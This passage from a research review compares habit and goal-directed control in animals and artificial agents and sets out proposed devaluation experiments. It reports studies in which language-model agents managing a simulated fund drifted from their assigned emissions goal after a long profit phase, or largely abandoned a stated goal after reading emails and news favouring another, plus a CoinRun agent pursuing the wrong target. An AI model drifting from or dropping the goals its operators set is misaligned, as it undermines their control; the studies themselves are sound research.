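Other simulations come closer to the animal test. In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011), Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray simulated an agent with separate habitual and goal-directed processes. The agent plans only when better information about its options seems worth the time. It changed its behaviour as soon as the outcome lost its value after 40 rewarded trials, but not after 240. By then, its value estimates for the two options hardly overlapped, so planning no longer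 seemed worthwhile.

Han, Doya and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, used neural networks and a simulated robot with a camera. The robot starts at the bottom of a T-shaped maze with an exit at each end of the crossbar. Before each move, it forms two "intentions", short lists of numbers that determine its action. It computes the habitual intention directly from what it has seen. For the goal-directed intention, it searches for numbers that its model predicts will lead to a goal image, such as the view from the left exit. Each intention has a variance σ² that reflects its uncertainty, and the robot acts on an average of the two, each weighted by 1/σ².

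For example, if both intentions have a standard deviation of 0.4, each contributes half. If practice lowers the habitual intention's standard deviation to 0.2, its weight becomes 25 against 6.25 for the other, so habit contributes 80%. This is close to the theory of Daw, Niv and Dayan, in which the more certain estimate guides behaviour. The averaging rule is part of the design, but the habitual intention became more certain through training.

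The left exit initially gave a reward of 1,000 and the right exit 500. After 40,000, 80,000, 160,000 or 320,000 steps of training, Han and colleagues cut the left exit's reward to zero and replaced the goal image with the view from the right exit. They then recorded the first two trials of 50 robots in each group. Robots with 40,000 or 80,000 steps of training chose the right exit significantly more often than before the change. Those with 160,000 or 320,000 steps changed their choices less, and the habitual intention had more weight in their actions.

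This is among the clearest cases of a neural network responding like an overtrained rat, although the test differed from the animal version in some ways. The robots kept learning during the two trials and could collect the reward at the right exit. The experimenters also gave them the new goal image, whereas a rat has to work out for itself what to do about food it no longer wants.

When the robots kept learning for longer, those with more training took more time to settle on the right exit. In this later period, the habitual intention became less certain in the robots with the most training, and they relied more on the goal-directed intention. The goal-directed intention also took longer to adjust, so a stronger habit does not fully explain the delay. Han and colleagues suggest that it adjusted slowly because training keeps the two intentions similar.

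Long training did not stop an earlier version of the robot from following new goals. In Han, Li and colleagues (2023), *Habits and Goals in Synergy*, robots trained for 400,000 steps in a maze where both exits gave the same reward, and learned to use either. With their weights fixed, they then received goals not used in training, such as reaching the place shown in a picture or avoiding the sight of a colour. They succeeded in at least 97% of attempts at each kind of goal. Practice with both exits may have helped. The robots also acted on the goal-directed intention alone, so habit could not directly interfere with it.

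### Flexible means and fixed ends

An agent can pursue a goal very flexibly and still be unable to give it up. Langosco and colleagues (2022) showed something similar in CoinRun, a video game in which the player crosses obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent could still cross unfamiliar obstacles, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

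The agents in the policy-confounding experiments performed poorly when something moved them off their usual route. The CoinRun agent could handle new layouts but headed for the wrong place. During training, it always reached the coin and the end of the level together, so it could not learn which one earned the reward. Neither more nor less training on the same levels would have fixed this. Putting the coin somewhere else in a small share of the training levels made the mistake much less common.

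Language-model agents can receive a new goal in words, so researchers can test more directly whether they abandon an old one. The experiment with the failing meeting tools did not show whether following a routine for longer makes it harder to leave. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, varied how long models pursued a temporary goal. They asked four models to manage a simulated investment fund. The main goal was to reduce the emissions of the companies the fund owned, but the opening instructions told the model to pursue profit first, until the fund met a target, and then return to the main goal. Each step was one quarter of trading, and the temporary phase lasted up to 64 steps.

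All four models did worse at returning to the main goal after a longer temporary phase. GPT-4o mini strayed substantially from the main goal after 16 steps. Even after 64 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the wrong kind of stock no more often than in a comparison run without the temporary goal, though it sometimes kept a few stocks it should have sold. The other models were also worse at selling their old stocks than at starting to buy the right ones.

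To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a filler message of the same length. Most of the problem disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the model's replies with nonsense. The more nonsense replies they included, the worse the models did afterwards, which suggests the models were copying the pattern of their own earlier replies. This evidence is only suggestive, because most correlations with the original results were not statistically significant.

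As with the meeting tools, the repetition was in the context, not the weights. Much stronger models have since replaced all four, and Arike and colleagues already considered the task too easy for models as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The same models could also give up a goal too easily. In a separate test, they received emails and news articles that favoured a competing goal but never instructed them to adopt it. When their assigned goal was profit, stated only briefly in the instructions, the share of the budget they invested in line with it fell by 51 to 93 percentage points. An agent should drop a temporary goal when instructed to, but it should not abandon its main goal because a shareholder complains. Willingness to change goals is therefore a poor measure of flexibility unless the test specifies which changes the agent should accept.

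Associations from training can also influence an agent that otherwise pursues its goal well. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent always succeeded when it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. In another grid, with two equally good paths, a useless key on one of them still influenced its behaviour. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The key was worthless in this task, but nobody had trained the agent to collect it there, so the result is weak evidence about overtraining.

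### Identical copies with brief and long training

Schulz and Scheuber have proposed, but not yet run, a devaluation experiment for artificial agents. They want to compare two explanations of compulsive behaviour in people. Either compulsive people have a poor grasp of what their actions lead to, or repetition has made their habits too strong. The second explanation is the overtraining hypothesis, so the experiment would also test whether long practice makes a network habitual.

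Two copies of an agent would train to earn rewards by responding to cues, one briefly and the other for much longer. The experimenters would then make one outcome worthless and test both copies without feedback. The table shows what each explanation predicts for an agent that keeps responding.

| Test | Poor grasp of outcomes | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| Compare brief and long training | Both copies keep responding | Only the copy with long training keeps responding |
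| Ask which response earns which outcome | The agent often doesn't know | The agent knows |
| Silence the pathway from cue to response | The agent still keeps responding | The agent stops |

Using identical copies removes differences in size, design and earlier training. Withholding feedback serves the same purpose as in the rat experiments. The question about outcomes identifies agents that have forgotten, or never learned, which outcome each response produces. Such an agent could be sensitive to the devaluation but unable to identify which response to stop.

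The experimenters could devalue the outcome silently, by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase, or tell the agent that it is worthless. In the silent version, the agent would need to encounter the outcome during that phase without making the response, as rats do when they eat pellets away from the lever. In the announced version, the message should name the outcome, not the response. To act on "blue tokens are now worthless", the agent has to remember which response earns blue tokens, but it could obey "stop pressing the left button" without remembering this.

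Language models need a further control because they learned from text that describes habits. A model might keep responding after long training because overtrained animals do so in that text. Schulz and Scheuber would therefore give an untrained copy a description of the whole training history and test it in the same way. If the copy also kept responding, the description alone would be enough to produce the behaviour. If the copy stopped, but could use a similar description in another task, the training must have done something that the description did not. Han's robots would not need this control because they never learned from text.

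Their wider list of controls covers other side effects of long training. Training a copy of the agent for the same number of steps on neutral material would show whether extra steps alone make it less responsive, as loss of plasticity might. Testing unrelated skills would show whether training had caused general damage. Starting a fresh conversation would prevent the agent from persisting just by copying its context, as Arike's models seem to have done.

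Silencing the pathway from cue to response would be the most informative test, because the agent's input stays the same and text about habits can't explain a change in its behaviour. It is also the hardest to carry out, because most networks have no separate habitual component to silence. Moskovitz and colleagues built an agent that has one, and removing that component reduced persistence, as the excess-habit explanation predicts. But they designed the agent with two components, and the same result would be stronger evidence in a network that had developed them through ordinary training.

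Schulz used matched copies in a related experiment. Pairs of small language models performed the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one model's rewards depended on what it did. That model later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs. The experiment did not include a copy that only read the training history, and it measured learning rather than the response to devaluation. Still, it shows that researchers can isolate one feature of an agent's experience by comparing matched copies.

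### Separating length from variety

Comparing brief with long training on one task would leave out variety, the factor that mattered most in many of the network experiments. The design could include more copies of the agent whose training changes from block to block. The numbers below are invented.

| Copy | Total trials | What changes during training | Trials with each link between response and outcome |
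|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, fixed | 1,000 | Nothing | 1,000 |
| Long, fixed | 20,000 | Nothing | 20,000 |
| Long, varied links | 20,000 | Which response earns which outcome, in 20 blocks | 1,000 |
| Long, varied worth | 20,000 | What the outcomes are worth | 20,000 |

The copy with varied links has as much total training as the long, fixed copy, but only as much practice with each link as the brief one. If it cut back its responding after devaluation as readily as the brief copy did, while the long, fixed copy kept responding, repetition of a single link would matter more than total training. If both long copies kept responding, this kind of variety would not be enough to prevent habits. Either result is possible, because learning to cope with reversals doesn't necessarily teach an agent to consider an outcome's value.

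The copy trained with varying outcome worth would practise something much closer to the test. Every copy would need an input showing the current worth of each outcome, but in the first three that input would never change during training. A network trained from scratch might then ignore it even after brief training, from lack of experience rather than habit. A language model would be a better subject because it can probably use such information from the start. The experiment could then show whether long, repetitive training weakens that ability.

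If the copy trained with outcomes of varying worth succeeds, it might be working out the consequences of each response, or it might have learned a stored response to the signal that an outcome is worthless. To help tell these apart, the experimenters could keep one outcome valuable throughout training while varying the worth of the others, then make that outcome worthless for the first time in the test.
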